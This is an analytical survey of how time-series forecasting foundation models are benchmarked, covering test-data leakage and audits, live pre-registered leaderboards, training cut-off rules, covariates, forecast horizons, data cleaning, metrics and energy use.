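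fev-bench also replaces a model's results on the tasks it has declared. It uses the scores of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest fully zero-shot univariate model when the benchmark came out. In the published results, this affected 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai 2.0, ten for TimesFM-2.5, eight each for Toto and FlowState, and one for TiRex. More than a quarter of Moirai 2.0's score thus comes from another company's model.

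Shchur and colleagues chose this over dropping the affected tasks, because dropping them for one model would make its score incomparable with the others, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark as more models were submitted. They also checked whether the replacement affects the ranking. When they left out Moirai 2.0 and removed the ten tasks that developers of any other model had declared as overlaps, the remaining models stayed in the same order. This is reassuring about declared overlaps, but the check doesn't cover undeclared ones.

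Replacement gives the developer of a strong model a reason to keep fev-bench's data out of pretraining. But if the model has already trained on the data, the developer has a reason not to declare it, because the model's good results would be replaced with Chronos-Bolt's. Even an honest developer can miss an overlap when a dataset has been renamed twice. Meyer and colleagues found signs that the original TimesFM paper tested the model on an hourly traffic dataset that was also in the model's pretraining data.

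The TIME benchmark uses newly collected data to avoid overlap with the training data of existing models. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) lists three weaknesses of relying on unused sources. Many developers don't publish their pretraining data, so nobody can be sure that a source is unused. Few clean tasks remain when a benchmark compares many models. Later models may also train on the new data once they are public. The paper instead recommends testing each model only on data from after its training cut-off, which also prevents indirect leakage. Comparing several models this way requires test data from after the latest of their cut-offs.

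### Can an audit detect leakage?

If developers can't or won't say what their models trained on, an outsider could try to find out by testing the model. Researchers have developed such tests mainly for language models, often checking whether a model is unusually good at predicting a particular text. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* that tests of single data points hardly beat guessing for foundation models with large training sets, so they recommend testing whole datasets at once.

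In time series forecasting, a low error also doesn't prove memorisation, because any good model can forecast a smooth series with a strong daily cycle, even one it has never seen. A model can also forecast a noisy series badly after training on it, so a high error doesn't show that the series was new to the model.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look at how a model learns instead of how well it forecasts. They fine-tune it on the suspect dataset for ten passes and record two things after each pass $t$: the loss $\ell_t$, which is the mean squared error, and the distance $w_t$ that the model's weights have moved from their starting point. From these they calculate how much the loss has fallen for each unit of movement:

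$$a_t = \frac{(\ell_0 - \ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}$$

Suppose two models each reduce their loss by 30%, but one model's weights move by 2 units and the other's by 0.5. Their efficiencies are 0.15 and 0.6. Li and colleagues regard the second model as more suspicious, since it seems to need only a small adjustment to use what it had already learned.

A model can also learn quickly because the dataset is easy. The audit therefore compares the model with four reference forecasters that were never pretrained on time series: two small neural networks with random starting weights, a combination of statistical methods, and VisionTS, which was pretrained on images. If the references learn just as quickly, the dataset is probably easy. A logistic regression turns the differences and ratios between the model and the references into a leakage score. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score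 of any dataset labelled clean in the calibration data, because they would rather miss a leak than wrongly accuse a developer.

The main assumption is questionable, because a model that had memorised a dataset well would start with a low loss and might have little left to learn from it. Efficiency was the most useful single measurement in the experiments, but still a very weak signal on its own.

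Li and colleagues tested the audit on six foundation models and 137 datasets. They had no certain labels, so they relied on the developers' documentation. They counted a dataset as leaked if official sources listed it as pretraining data, and as clean otherwise. The main results, averaged over the six models, were:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0 |
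| Loss before fine-tuning | 0.528 | 0.044 |
| Audit without references | 0.539 | 0.032 |
| Audit with all four references | 0.603 | 0.125 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaked datasets that the audit correctly flags and the share of clean datasets that it correctly clears. A perfect audit would have a correlation (the Matthews coefficient) of 1. So the audit is better than looking at the loss alone, but still closer to guessing than to a reliable test.

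Pooling all the models' results raises the correlation to 0.498, but this figure probably overstates how well the audit works. According to the labels, Moirai 1 had trained on 132 of the 137 datasets and TimesFM 2.0 on only 12. An audit could therefore do well on the pooled results by rating Moirai 1 as more likely to have seen any given dataset, even if it couldn't tell which datasets either model had seen.

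Some labels are also doubtful. All 20 datasets labelled clean for Moirai 2.0 come from GIFT-Eval's training and test data, and Moirai 2.0's developers say they trained the model on some of that training data. Correctly detecting this would count as a false alarm, so the labels may make the audit look worse than it is.

Li and colleagues then applied the finished audit to 50 datasets from TIME, which were assembled after all six models had been released. The audit cleared 292 of the 300 model-dataset pairs, or 97.3%. Li and colleagues treat these data as known to be clean, so the other eight pairs are false alarms: four for Moirai 1 and two each for Chronos and TiRex.

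This shows that the audit rarely flags a model wrongly, at least on data like these. It doesn't show whether the audit catches leaks, because there were none in the test. An audit that cleared everything would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the result adds little support to the claim that TIME is free of leakage, although Li and colleagues present it as support.

Together, the two experiments give a rough idea of how informative a verdict is. If the audit also cleared 97.3% of the clean datasets in the main experiment, a balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it caught only about 23% of the leaked ones. If half of a benchmark's datasets had leaked, a "leaked" verdict would then raise the probability that a dataset had leaked from 50% to about 90%, but a "clean" verdict would lower it only to 44%. An audit like this could provide a good reason to ask a developer about a dataset,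 but it can't certify that a leaderboard entry is zero-shot.

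## Can models be tested on data that does not exist yet?

A benchmark that collects forecasts before the outcomes exist doesn't have to detect leakage of test data. *TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) calls this forecast pre-registration. The platform it describes holds 14 small forecasting contests a day, all on energy data.

### How a round works

One of the 14 challenges covers electricity generation. It uses 24 series from SMARD, the data platform of Germany's energy regulator, with a value every 15 minutes. Each day's round has five steps:

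1. At 20:00 UTC, the platform opens the round and gives participants the last 1,000 values of each series, which cover about ten days.
2. Participants run their models and upload forecasts for the next 96 values, or one day.
3. Registration closes at 20:14, before the next value appears. The platform rejects anything later.
4. Over the following day, the real values come in.
5. The platform computes each model's MASE, averages it over the series and compares the models in pairs.

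No model can have trained on the test values or on other series from the same period, because neither exists yet. Developers also can't choose the version that does best on the test data. But a model may still have trained on earlier values of the same SMARD series, and the deadline gives no way to detect this.

A platform that receives only forecasts also can't check how participants made them. One such platform is *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026), where participants may use any data available before the deadline, including private weather forecasts, and describing their inputs is optional. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) instead runs every model itself at 11:30 each morning on inputs that it saves and publishes, so anyone can reproduce a forecast. However, this requires companies to hand over their code and prevents them from using private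 data.

### TS-Arena's results for 2025

TS-Arena began with 186 series from SMARD, from the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, and from Gridstatus, which collects data from American grid operators. In each challenge, models forecast either one day of 15-minute values or three days of hourly ones. Meyer and colleagues entered 20 versions of foundation models and three simple baselines, but no ARIMA or ETS.

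To avoid starting with an empty leaderboard, they ran all of 2025 retrospectively, which gave more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million test values. These results are therefore not pre-registered. They guarded against leakage instead by letting each model enter only from its release date. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon intensity in the Nordic power grid, likewise doesn't count forecasts as live if the researchers made them when the outcomes were already known, even if the forecast dates fall after the model's release.

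The round counts suggest that TS-Arena didn't always follow its rule. Fingrid's two challenges each have one round a day, so Chronos-2, released on 17 October, could have entered at most 152 rounds by the end of the year. The published table lists 439, about as many as if one of the two challenges had included Chronos-2 all year, so some of its results probably date from before its release.

Meyer and colleagues rank the models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. These are some of the ratings at the end of 2025:

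| Model | Rounds | Elo | 95% interval | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 1188–1371 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 1184–1343 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1,150 | 1263 | 1167–1350 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 1138–1326 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 5,090 | 1214 | 1126–1308 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 810–1039 | 0.975 |

On the usual chess scale, Chronos-2's rating means it should beat seasonal naive in about 89% of rounds but beat TiRex in only 53%. The rating intervals of the leading models overlap heavily.

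The table doesn't support Meyer and colleagues' claim that the intervals narrow as a model completes more rounds. Chronos-Bolt Base has completed more than three times as many rounds as Chronos-2, and its interval is just as wide. The likely reason is that the intervals come from replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, which measures how much a rating depends on the order of the contests, not whether other weeks would have produced a different ranking. On its website, TS-Arena now uses an "Arena Score" instead of these ratings, based on the ratio of two models' errors on each series. It has also added Toto, TabPFN-TS and MOMENT.

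### Do live rankings differ from static ones?

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. In all three, Chronos-2 came first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. TS-Arena's order is similar, although Moirai 2.0 does better there.

Their own live benchmark gave a very different order. It collects public data such as river levels, air quality, bitcoin prices and Wikipedia page views, and its main results cover June 2026. A third live benchmark, by Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, forecasts activity in 400 software projects on GitHub, with results up to 12 February 2026. Four foundation models appear in all of these comparisons, and this is how they rank among themselves:

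| Model | Static benchmarks | TS-Arena (Elo) | Impermanent (CRPS) | LiveHouse-TS (CRPS) | LiveHouse-TS (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| TiRex | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Wen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks miss how well models cope with changing data, but the way LiveHouse-TS collects forecasts could more simply explain at least part of the reversal. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on squared error but ranked below ARIMA on CRPS. A model with such accurate central forecasts would need very bad quantiles to rank that low. LiveHouse-TS gets its forecasts through online interfaces, and if an interface returns only a point forecast, the benchmark constructs an approximate distribution or treats the single number as the whole distribution (the paper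 describes both). If this happened to TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex, their CRPS is a poor measure of the models' own probabilistic forecasts.

The weekly rankings also suggest that the benchmark changed how it obtained the quantiles. From the end of June to late July, first place on CRPS alternated between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. In the main results for June, three of these four had been the worst foundation models on CRPS. Changing data could also cause such a sudden recovery, but that seems less likely.

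The results from Impermanent are also preliminary. Its hourly results cover only four days. Garza and colleagues divide each score by the score of a forecast of zero at every step. Even TimesFM-2.5 had a median scaled CRPS of 1.055, slightly worse than forecasting zero, and the other three foundation models were above 2. Many software projects presumably have long stretches without activity, when zero is the correct forecast.

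On each of the live benchmarks, the best foundation models beat the statistical methods included. On Impermanent, all four foundation models have better average ranks on both MASE and CRPS than any of the statistical methods, which include automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta. Leakage therefore can't be the only reason foundation models do well on static benchmarks.

### A "future-only" ranking that isn't yet live

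TSFM.ai, a service that hosts forecasting models, runs a benchmark called FUTURE-TS. The service advertises a "future-only ranking", meaning that the test values weren't available when the developers finished the model. *FUTURE-TS Empirical Benchmarking* (LePage and Hultgren, 2026) describes a test of 52 models from the service's own catalogue on 15 tasks, including unemployment, river flow and pedestrian counts. Each model received the history that would have been available on the forecast date.

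Only three of the 15 tasks are "live", but they make up 40% of the overall score. This helped Datadog's Toto-2.0-1B, which came first overall and first on the live tasks, but eighth on the seven public development tasks. By average rank over all tasks, Chronos-2 was first and Toto-2.0-1B fifth, though their intervals overlapped.

The published FUTURE-TS results come from a single run, refreshed on 4 June 2026. One live task has a horizon of four weeks and six test windows, so at least some of the outcomes must have existed before the models made their forecasts. LePage and Hultgren also acknowledge that they don't have statements from all the developers about the models' training data. The website lists repeated live runs and fixed submission windows as future work. FUTURE-TS aims to be "future-only", but for now it is a retrospective test with careful rules about dates.

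### Testing only after the training cut-off

The benchmark TimesX, from researchers at Google and Georgia Tech, openly uses past data and follows the cut-off rule they recommend in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (July 2026). It has 190 series of weekly Google searches, daily commodity prices and daily exchange rates, along with text about relevant events. The researchers plan to add new data every three months.

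To measure what happens at the cut-off, they took the 120 search series and two language models whose knowledge ends in June 2024. They kept the prompts the same and compared the relative MASE before and after that date:

| Model | Kind | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | forecasting model | 0.563 | 0.573 |
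| Moirai-2.0 | forecasting model | 0.691 | 0.696 |

After the cut-off, Gemini's error rose by about 15% and DeepSeek's by 12%, while the two forecasting models' errors changed by less than 2%. As a result, Gemini went from beating TimesFM-2.5 to losing to it.

The forecasting models serve as a control. Their nearly constant errors across the two periods suggest that the series didn't become much harder to predict from past values. According to the researchers, the documentation of these models' pretraining data rules out leakage in both periods, so the comparison can't show whether forecasting models benefit when their pretraining data contain the test period.

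Leakage is a likely cause of the language models' losses, but outdated knowledge could have the same effect. Suppose a model is forecasting searches for a new phone in September 2024. Anyone forecasting at the time would have known that the phone went on sale in August, but a model whose knowledge ends in June doesn't. The model does know about launches before its cut-off, and using that knowledge is fair if the launch came before the forecast date. Errors for each month after June 2024 could help to separate the two effects, because knowledge goes out of date gradually, whereas memorised answers stop helping at the cut-off.

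Less informative descriptions of events in the later period could also have contributed to the jump, since they would worsen the forecasts of models that read text but not of models that use only numbers. Both language models have the same cut-off, so the experiment tests only one date, and something unusual about the second half of 2024 could have affected both. Repeating the experiment with models whose knowledge ends in other months would show whether the jump moves with the cut-off.

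Text creates a further risk of leakage, because an article found today may reveal what happened after the forecast date. The TimesX researchers checked 50 event dates by hand and found that 2% were too early, which could let a model read about an event before it happened. For *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark that combines forecasts with text, 47 specialists checked 500 tasks. The benchmark's checking system reduced leakage of future information from 8.6% to 1.6%.

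A cut-off rule gives results immediately, but it depends on developers reporting the cut-off date correctly, and the usable test period shrinks with each newer model. The main TimesX results use forecasts from July 2024 onwards. Some newer language models could be tested only on data from after January 2025, and the data end in October 2025. Developers can also tune a model on the period after its cut-off, which pre-registration prevents.

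### What live testing costs

A live test takes at least as long as the forecast horizon. TS-Arena ranks a model only after four weeks of results, even though most forecasts cover just a few days. A monthly series with an 18-month horizon, as in the M4 competition, would take a year and a half to produce one result, and ten tests without overlap would take 15 years. Live benchmarks therefore contain mostly hourly and daily data. LiveHouse-TS includes China's yearly GDP, but that series gains only one value a year.

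These benchmarks also cover a narrow range of subjects, because their data must be public and arrive quickly. Companies rarely publish their daily sales, for instance. TS-Arena and EnergyBench cover only energy, and Impermanent covers only GitHub. LiveHouse-TS covers 11 domains, but often uses data from only one location per domain, such as one river gauge or one ocean buoy, and four of its 17 datasets are bitcoin prices.

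Scores from different months are hard to compare because the test keeps changing. In TS-Arena's results for 2025, Chronos-2 has a worse average MASE than Chronos-Bolt Base (0.732 against 0.723) but a higher Elo rating. This is partly because the difficult Fingrid series make up 30% of Chronos-2's rounds but only 14% of Chronos-Bolt's. Weighting the challenges the same way for both models would lower Chronos-2's average to about 0.70, if Chronos-Bolt's weights were used. The comparison would still be unfair because most of Chronos-2's rounds took place in autumn and winter.

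Benchmarks can reduce this problem by comparing two models only on rounds that both entered, as TS-Arena and LiveHouse-TS do. Energy-Arena calculates separate scores for the last 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. A new model can then be compared fairly over the last month, but it takes a year to see how it performs in every season.

Finally, a live benchmark needs continual maintenance. LiveHouse-TS left seven of its 17 datasets out of its first results because the feeds had gaps. Genov and colleagues found that the main European source lacked 12% of Belgium's quarter-hourly wind values in September 2026, and that its solar series for the Netherlands covered only about 1% of the country's capacity. They switched to another Dutch source and didn't score the forecasts made for the old series. Grid operators also revise their figures, so EnergyBench checks for revisions until three days after delivery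 and rescores a day if the revisions are large enough.

A live leaderboard lasts only as long as its maintainers keep running it, while a fixed dataset remains usable. TS-Arena therefore publishes a quarterly archive of past rounds, so researchers can test a new model without waiting for new rounds. They may use only models whose training data end before the archived rounds begin.

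## Do the test tasks resemble real forecasting work?

Even a fair benchmark without leakage can set a different problem from the one forecasters face at work. A supermarket planner who forecasts next week's ice cream sales knows the price, the planned promotions and the weather forecast. Most benchmarks give a model only the past sales, without these additional variables, called covariates. Shchur and colleagues list eight other general benchmarks, including BasicTS+, TFB, GIFT-Eval and TIME, and none has any tasks with covariates. Covariates are sometimes available but left out, as when TIME kept only the prices from an electricity-price dataset that fev-bench uses with its covariates.

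### Prices, promotions and weather

The current version of fev-bench has 46 tasks with covariates, though some descriptions count only 42. The other four have only static covariates. They come from a dataset of restaurant visitors and from three versions of a dataset on database servers. Of the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, 30 include covariates whose future values the model receives, and 12 have only past values. Retail and energy account for 33 of the 42. Some examples are:

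| Task | Horizon | Covariates with known future values |
|---|---|---|
| Rossmann drugstore sales | 48 days | promotions, holidays, opening days |
| M5 retail sales | 28 days | prices, calendar events, food-stamp days |
| German electricity prices | 24 hours | forecasts of demand and of solar and wind generation |
| Air quality in an Italian city | 168 hours | weather |

Shchur and colleagues ran two foundation models on the 42 tasks with and without covariates. Adding covariates raised Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0% and TabPFN-TS's from 34.1% to 42.5%, which means their errors fell by about 10% and 13%. Forecasting several target series jointly lowered the errors of Chronos-2 and Toto by only about 1% on the 35 multivariate tasks.

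Covariates also explain most of Chronos-2's lead on these tasks. TiRex, which doesn't use covariates, has a skill score of 38.7% on the same tasks. Chronos-2's error is 4% lower than TiRex's without covariates and 14% lower with them. On all 100 tasks the difference is 8%, so a retailer who looked only at the overall score would underestimate Chronos-2's lead on the tasks with covariates.

### When covariates make forecasts worse

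In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues at The Forecasting Company ran the same kind of test on t0-alpha and reported the result for each task. On the 30 tasks with known future covariates, supplying them raised the skill score from 36.7% to 43.0% (95% interval for the gain, 2.2 to 10.9 points), but the forecasts improved on 19 tasks and got worse on the other 11. On the 12 tasks with only past covariates, the skill score rose from 32.9% to 35.6%, and the forecasts improved on nine.

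The effects varied widely. The error fell by 51% on German electricity prices and by 43% on daily Rossmann sales, while the largest increase was 15%, on a 15-minute electricity series with weather data. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, the covariates changed the error by less than 2%, possibly because every month has about the same number of food-stamp days, so they don't help much in predicting monthly totals. t0-alpha had been trained on M5 data, so the M5 results aren't zero-shot.

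Meyer and colleagues then shifted the two German covariates in time to check whether t0-alpha used their hour-by-hour timing. A shift of 16 hours roughly doubled the error, bringing it to about the same level as leaving the covariates out. So the model does use the timing, at least on this task. The 11 failures suggest that it can't reliably ignore unhelpful covariates.

These gains also depend on which data count as known in advance. The German task is realistic because its covariates are forecasts that the grid operator issues a day ahead. The air-quality task supplies weather for the whole coming week, apparently from measurements made during that week. A real forecaster would have only a weather forecast, which is much less accurate by the seventh day.

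A test on hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, has the same problem, because it gives models the actual temperature of the day they are forecasting. Meyer and colleagues compared forecasts for the last two months of 2024 from models that could use up to 8,192 hours of history. The six models that also used temperature and holidays had errors of 324 to 394 megawatts, compared with 433 and 454 for the two that didn't. Some of that advantage would disappear if the models were given forecast temperatures instead.

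Macrocosm, a company that builds simulations of the US power grid, avoided this problem in a test for the t0 report. At nine in the morning, each model forecast the next day's hourly electricity prices in Texas, using only information available then, including 21 covariates. From January 2024 to May 2026, the five models with built-in support for covariates had mean absolute errors of $13.78 to $15.22 per megawatt-hour. TimesFM-2.5, which lacks it, had an error of $16.76, and repeating the prices of the latest complete day gave $23.57. TimesFM-2.5 is also older than most of the others, so covariates may explain only part of the difference.

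### Horizons without a decision behind them

The usual long-horizon tests require forecasts of up to 720 steps, whatever the dataset. That is five days for Weather, 30 days for the electricity transformer readings in ETTh1, and about two years for daily exchange rates. It's hard to think of a decision that depends on a transformer's readings at a particular hour a month from now.

GIFT-Eval's medium and long horizons are fixed multiples of the short one, so they have the same weakness. fev-bench keeps the original horizon for data from forecasting competitions, such as 39 weeks for Walmart sales. For most other data, it sets the horizon by sampling frequency, so daily hospital admissions and daily transformer readings both have a 28-day horizon.

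A horizon can also be too long to tell good models from bad ones. Wind is chaotic, so hourly wind forecasts lose most of their value after about a week. Beyond that point, a benchmark mainly tests how well a model reproduces typical conditions for the time of day and season.

These benchmarks also start every forecast at the first step after the last known value, but many real forecasts start after a gap. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a clothing buyer who orders winter stock in spring and so needs a forecast for six to nine months ahead. The gap is shorter in the Texas test, where the forecast day begins 15 hours after the models run.

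Qiao and colleagues tried to base TIME's horizons on how people would use the forecasts. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each dataset's sampling frequency and application, and combined its suggestions with their own knowledge. For free spaces in Singapore's car parks, the horizons are four hours (for drivers already on their way), one day (for planning the next day's commute) and one week (the shortest period that covers both weekdays and weekends). For hourly wind data from China, they are one day, three days and one week.

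These horizons are more sensible than a universal 720 steps, but data frequency still seems to determine many of them. All but one of the monthly datasets have a horizon of 12 months. TIME's ocean current data come from one network of Australian sensors, yet the longest horizon is three days for readings taken every 5 to 20 minutes and two weeks for hourly averages. How far ahead a ship's captain or port operator needs to plan doesn't depend on how often the sensor takes a reading.

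### How TIME selects and cleans its data

Qiao and colleagues collected data from government websites, research and industry partners, public repositories and competitions. They first removed irrelevant variables, series that were too short and series with too many gaps. A program then checked the rest in five steps:

1. It fills in missing timestamps and moves misaligned ones to the nearest regular time.
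2. It flags series with too many missing values and series that hardly change, for instance because their five most common values make up at least half the data.
3. It tests for white noise, meaning values with no detectable relationship to earlier ones, and flags such series as unpredictable.
4. It replaces extreme outliers with the previous valid value.
5. It flags pairs of variables that are so closely correlated that one may be redundant.

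People made the final decisions, with advice from Gemini. For example, they treated closely correlated car parks as redundant but kept closely correlated economic indicators, because those relationships are part of how an economy works.

This removes obvious errors, but it can also remove difficulties that forecasters face in practice. A slow-selling product with no sales on most days would fail the second check, though a reviewer could decide to keep it. The outlier rule replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of nearby values) from the local median. If nearby electricity prices have a median of 100 and an interquartile range of 20, the rule would replace a price of 300 even if a real shortage caused it. Qiao and colleagues chose such a wide limit to preserve real spikes, but no fixed limit can separate every real spike from a faulty reading.

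TIME also draws heavily on one source. Thirteen of its 50 datasets come from Australia's marine monitoring system. Each of these has three horizons, so they provide 39 of the 98 tasks, while sales data provide four. Two of the four sales tasks and the three tasks on factory sensors use simulated data. Another dataset contains the seasonal adjustment factors for US car production, which are the output of a statistical procedure. The data are new to most benchmarks, but the overall score on TIME depends more on marine forecasts than on sales forecasts.

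### Averaging by task or by variable

Qiao and colleagues tested 12 foundation models. TIME's main score gives every task the same weight. For their analysis of patterns, they instead gave every variable the same weight. The last column below combines their separate results for stationary and non-stationary variables (83.4% and 16.6% of the total) into one relative MASE:

| Model | CRPS by task | MASE by task | MASE by variable |
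|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.607 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.567 | 0.669 | 0.624 |
| TiRex | 0.573 | 0.683 | 0.649 |
| Toto | 0.584 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.588 | 0.703 | 0.648 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.620 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.620 | 0.733 | 0.695 |
| Kairos | 0.644 | 0.739 | 0.699 |
| Sundial | 0.663 | 0.758 | 0.676 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 0.689 | 0.788 | 0.750 |
| VisionTS++ | 0.671 | 0.805 | 0.744 |
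| Moirai | 0.666 | 0.826 | 0.781 |

Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 lead either way, but averaging by variable moves Moirai 2.0 from fifth place to third, almost level with TiRex, and Sundial from ninth to seventh.

The reason is probably that the two averages measure performance on very different data. Processor use on Microsoft's cloud servers accounts for about 71% of TIME's 6,625 variables but only three of its 98 tasks. A cloud company might prefer the average by variable, while someone who wants a model for many kinds of data would prefer the average by task. Qiao and colleagues do not settle which is better in general.

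### Results by type of pattern

A hospital and a railway may have series that behave alike, so Qiao and colleagues also grouped variables by pattern instead of subject. They split each series into a trend $T$, a seasonal part $S$ and a remainder $R$. The strength of the trend is then

$$F_{\text{trend}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(T + R)}\right)$$

If the remainder has a variance of 2 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 10, the trend strength is 0.8. Seasonal strength uses the same formula with $S$ in place of $T$. Other features include stationarity and complexity, which is high when a series has no dominant cycle and looks like noise. For features measured on a scale, the median over all variables separates "strong" from "weak".

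The models differ most on regular series:

| Variables | Best relative MASE | Worst relative MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Strong seasonality | 0.565 | 0.846 |
| Weak seasonality | 0.654 | 0.732 |
| Low complexity | 0.578 | 0.855 |
| High complexity | 0.647 | 0.708 |

Chronos-2 has the best score in all four rows. The original Moirai has the worst score on the regular series in the first and third rows, where seasonal naive is a strong baseline. Choosing the right model therefore matters more for data with clear daily cycles than for noisy data, where the best model is only 9% ahead of the worst.

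Some ranks also depend on whether a series is stationary. Toto is third on non-stationary variables and sixth on stationary ones. This could help a user choose a model, but here too, most of the variables come from cloud servers, so the pattern might not hold for other data, such as hospital admissions.

### Is a flat forecast a failure?

Long-horizon papers usually rank models by MSE and MAE on the same few datasets. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, call this a "metric monoculture" and ask what has really improved when a new model lowers the MSE by 0.003. In their example of a typical results table, three methods from 2025 have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 at 96 steps. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that researchers now optimise for such differences and neglect whether a forecast preserves trends and seasonal patterns or helps anyone make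 a decision.

In one example from TIME, TimesFM 2.5 forecast a smooth line for a signal from a metro train's air compressor, missing the spikes despite a MASE of 0.662. Qiao and colleagues found that foundation models often produce nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series. The score alone doesn't show whether a forecast captures the pattern or just stays near the average.

A flat forecast can be the right one. Suppose a machine's load is zero except for one spike of 100, which is equally likely to come in any of the next four hours. A forecast of zero throughout has a total absolute error of 100. A forecast that puts the spike in one of those hours has a 25% chance of being right. Otherwise its error is 200, because it misses the real spike and predicts a false one. Its expected error is therefore 150, which is higher than the flat forecast's. Predicting the spike in a particular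 hour lowers the expected error only if the spike has more than a 50% chance of coming in that hour.

In the same example, MASE doesn't measure whether a model can warn of a spike. A model that can predict a spike within four hours, but not in which hour, should give the same median forecast as one that predicts no spike, though the first could have warned the machine's operator. A quantile forecast can express the warning. Each hour has a 25% chance of a spike, so the 0.9 quantile should be 100 in all four hours, which improves the CRPS. But if the spike could come in any of the next 24 hours, the chance per hour is only about 4%. Even the 0.9 quantile should then be zero, so the warning can't improve the score on benchmarks that stop at that quantile.

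Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also accept that smoothing over isolated outliers can be right, which fits poorly with their proposal to measure features such as trend strength and randomness in the forecasts. A good forecast of the average outcome is smoother than the data because it leaves out unpredictable noise, so a test that rewards forecasts for looking like the data could favour invented spikes.

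Their proposal to examine errors window by window is more useful. Researchers can then check whether a flat forecast missed something predictable, for example by finding another model that times the spikes correctly across many windows. These models can predict regular spikes. In other TIME examples, TimesFM 2.5 correctly predicts the daily peaks in Finnish traffic and the sharp yearly dips in the car-production data.

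### What a fixed file leaves out

Statistical offices often revise economic figures after first publishing them, but a benchmark file usually contains only one version. fev-bench uses the August 2025 edition of FRED-MD, a collection of US economic data. One task using this data has 20 test windows of 12 months each. If these don't overlap, the earliest forecast starts around 2005, but the model receives the 2025 version of the earlier figures instead of the version a forecaster would have had in 2005.

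In practice, data also arrive late. At nine in the morning, the latest complete day of Texas prices is the previous day. In an ordinary benchmark, every value up to the cut-off is available immediately.

Missing values can make forecasts much worse. Meyer and colleagues deleted half the history from 12 GIFT-Eval tasks and measured how much the CRPS rose:

| Model | Scattered values missing | Whole blocks missing |
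|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 18% | 11% |
| TiRex | 32% | 17% |
| t0-alpha | 31% | 28% |

Chronos-2 did best partly because it forecast the series in each dataset jointly, so it could use one series to compensate for gaps in another. An ordinary leaderboard hardly shows this difference, because the three models' overall CRPS scores on clean GIFT-Eval data are within 2% of one another.

Irregularly sampled data is harder to represent because the main benchmarks require a value at every regular time step. A nurse, for example, may measure a patient's temperature three times in one hour and then not again until morning. TIME includes machine logs with irregular timestamps, but only after converting them to hourly data. The conversion makes models easy to compare, but it means the benchmark doesn't test how well they handle the original timing.

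New products are also missing, because fev-bench requires at least $2H + 1$ past values before the first test window. A task with a 28-day horizon therefore excludes any product with fewer than 57 days of sales. A short history doesn't always reduce accuracy much. When t0-alpha was given only the last 64 values, its CRPS rose by 3.7% on daily and less frequent data, but by 42% on hourly data.

A model that uses only past values has no input when a series has no history. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a future model could use a new product's photograph, category and description to find similar products and learn from their sales. None of the main benchmarks could test this, because every series in them has a history.

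## What besides forecast error decides whether a model is useful?

Two models with the same MASE can differ greatly in how much they cost a company to run, how useful their forecasts are for making decisions, and how easily the company can notice when those forecasts go wrong.

### Training time, inference time, memory and energy

Users of a foundation model skip the training, but each forecast takes more computation than one from a small linear model. When users train a model themselves, much of the computation happens before the first forecast. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, needed 4,305 hours of computing time to find good settings for two kinds of model on nine retail datasets. One of them, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, trains in minutes once its settings are chosen.

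*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption* (Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues, 2026) measures how much electricity ten foundation models use to forecast two datasets, School and MeteoSwiss, zero-shot. Every model received 512 past values and forecast the next 64. An external power unit measured the electricity, and the program CodeCarbon also estimated it.

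Accuracy depended heavily on the dataset, while energy use depended mainly on the model's architecture. Chronos-Bolt was consistently fast and energy-efficient. TimesFM had the lowest errors on MeteoSwiss and also used little energy, whereas Moirai-MoE used much more energy for similar errors. In these tests, better forecasts didn't require more energy. The fixed window of 512 values makes the comparison fair, but some current models accept 8,192 values or more, and longer inputs take more computation. Guibert and colleagues also report energy per billion parameters, which can mislead because a model with twice the parameters looks more efficient even if it uses 50% more energy.

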